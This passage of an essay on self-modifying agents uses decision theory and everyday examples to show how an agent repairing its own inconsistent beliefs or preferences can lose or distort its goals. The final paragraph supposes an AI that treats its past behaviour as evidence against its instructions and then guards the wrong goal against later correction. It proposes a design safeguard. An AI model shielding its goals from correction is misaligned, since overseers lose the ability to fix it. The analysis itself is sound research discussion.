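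UDT 1.0 gives this argument some formal support. When a UDT 1.0 agent faces a problem like the one with the buttons, it has an incentive to modify itself towards UDT 1.1, which improves its decisions without changing its utility function. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggests a simpler case, in which a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly has a small fault introduced into its code, but its objective stays the same. If the faulty program were a general enough optimiser and could edit itself, it would try to restore its original code, because the original is better at winning.

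The stallholder fits this pattern, because she would stop losing money on swaps if she combined the two forecasts and stuck to one decision. The historian does not, because rewriting her mind would not reveal which of her claims are false. An agent that wants accurate beliefs has no reason to make itself consistent by discarding claims when most of them are true.

When repair is worthwhile, the agent has to do it with the same reasoning that needs repairing. A classical agent that can prove everything can also prove that any proposed repair preserves its goals, so its approval doesn't show that a repair is safe. An agent that keeps its beliefs in separate fragments avoids this problem, but the repair it makes can depend on which fragment is active at the time. If the stallholder rewrites herself while talking to farmers, she might make the forecast of rain permanent. She would be consistent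 and would still want money, but she could do worse than before if the weather stayed dry.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to win the trust of others. A more basic limit on their argument is that it starts with an agent whose goals are already definite and separate from its beliefs. The basketball coach's preferences form a cycle only because of mistaken beliefs about the players' heights. Measuring the players would remove the cycle, and the coach would still want the tallest one. But suppose an agent had the same cycle among three things it wanted for their own sake. The smallest change that would make its preferences transitive is to reverse one of them, and each of the three possible reversals would give it a different favourite. No measurement would show which reversal kept the agent's original goal.

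The same problem arises if the contradiction is about the goal itself. Suppose an agent's instructions and past behaviour point to different goals, as they did for some models in the goal drift experiments. If the agent treats both as evidence of its goal when it rewrites itself to be consistent, it might conclude that the instructions were the mistake and then guard the wrong goal against later correction. Its designers could protect the intended goal by storing it separately and ranking it above anything the agent infers from its own behaviour.
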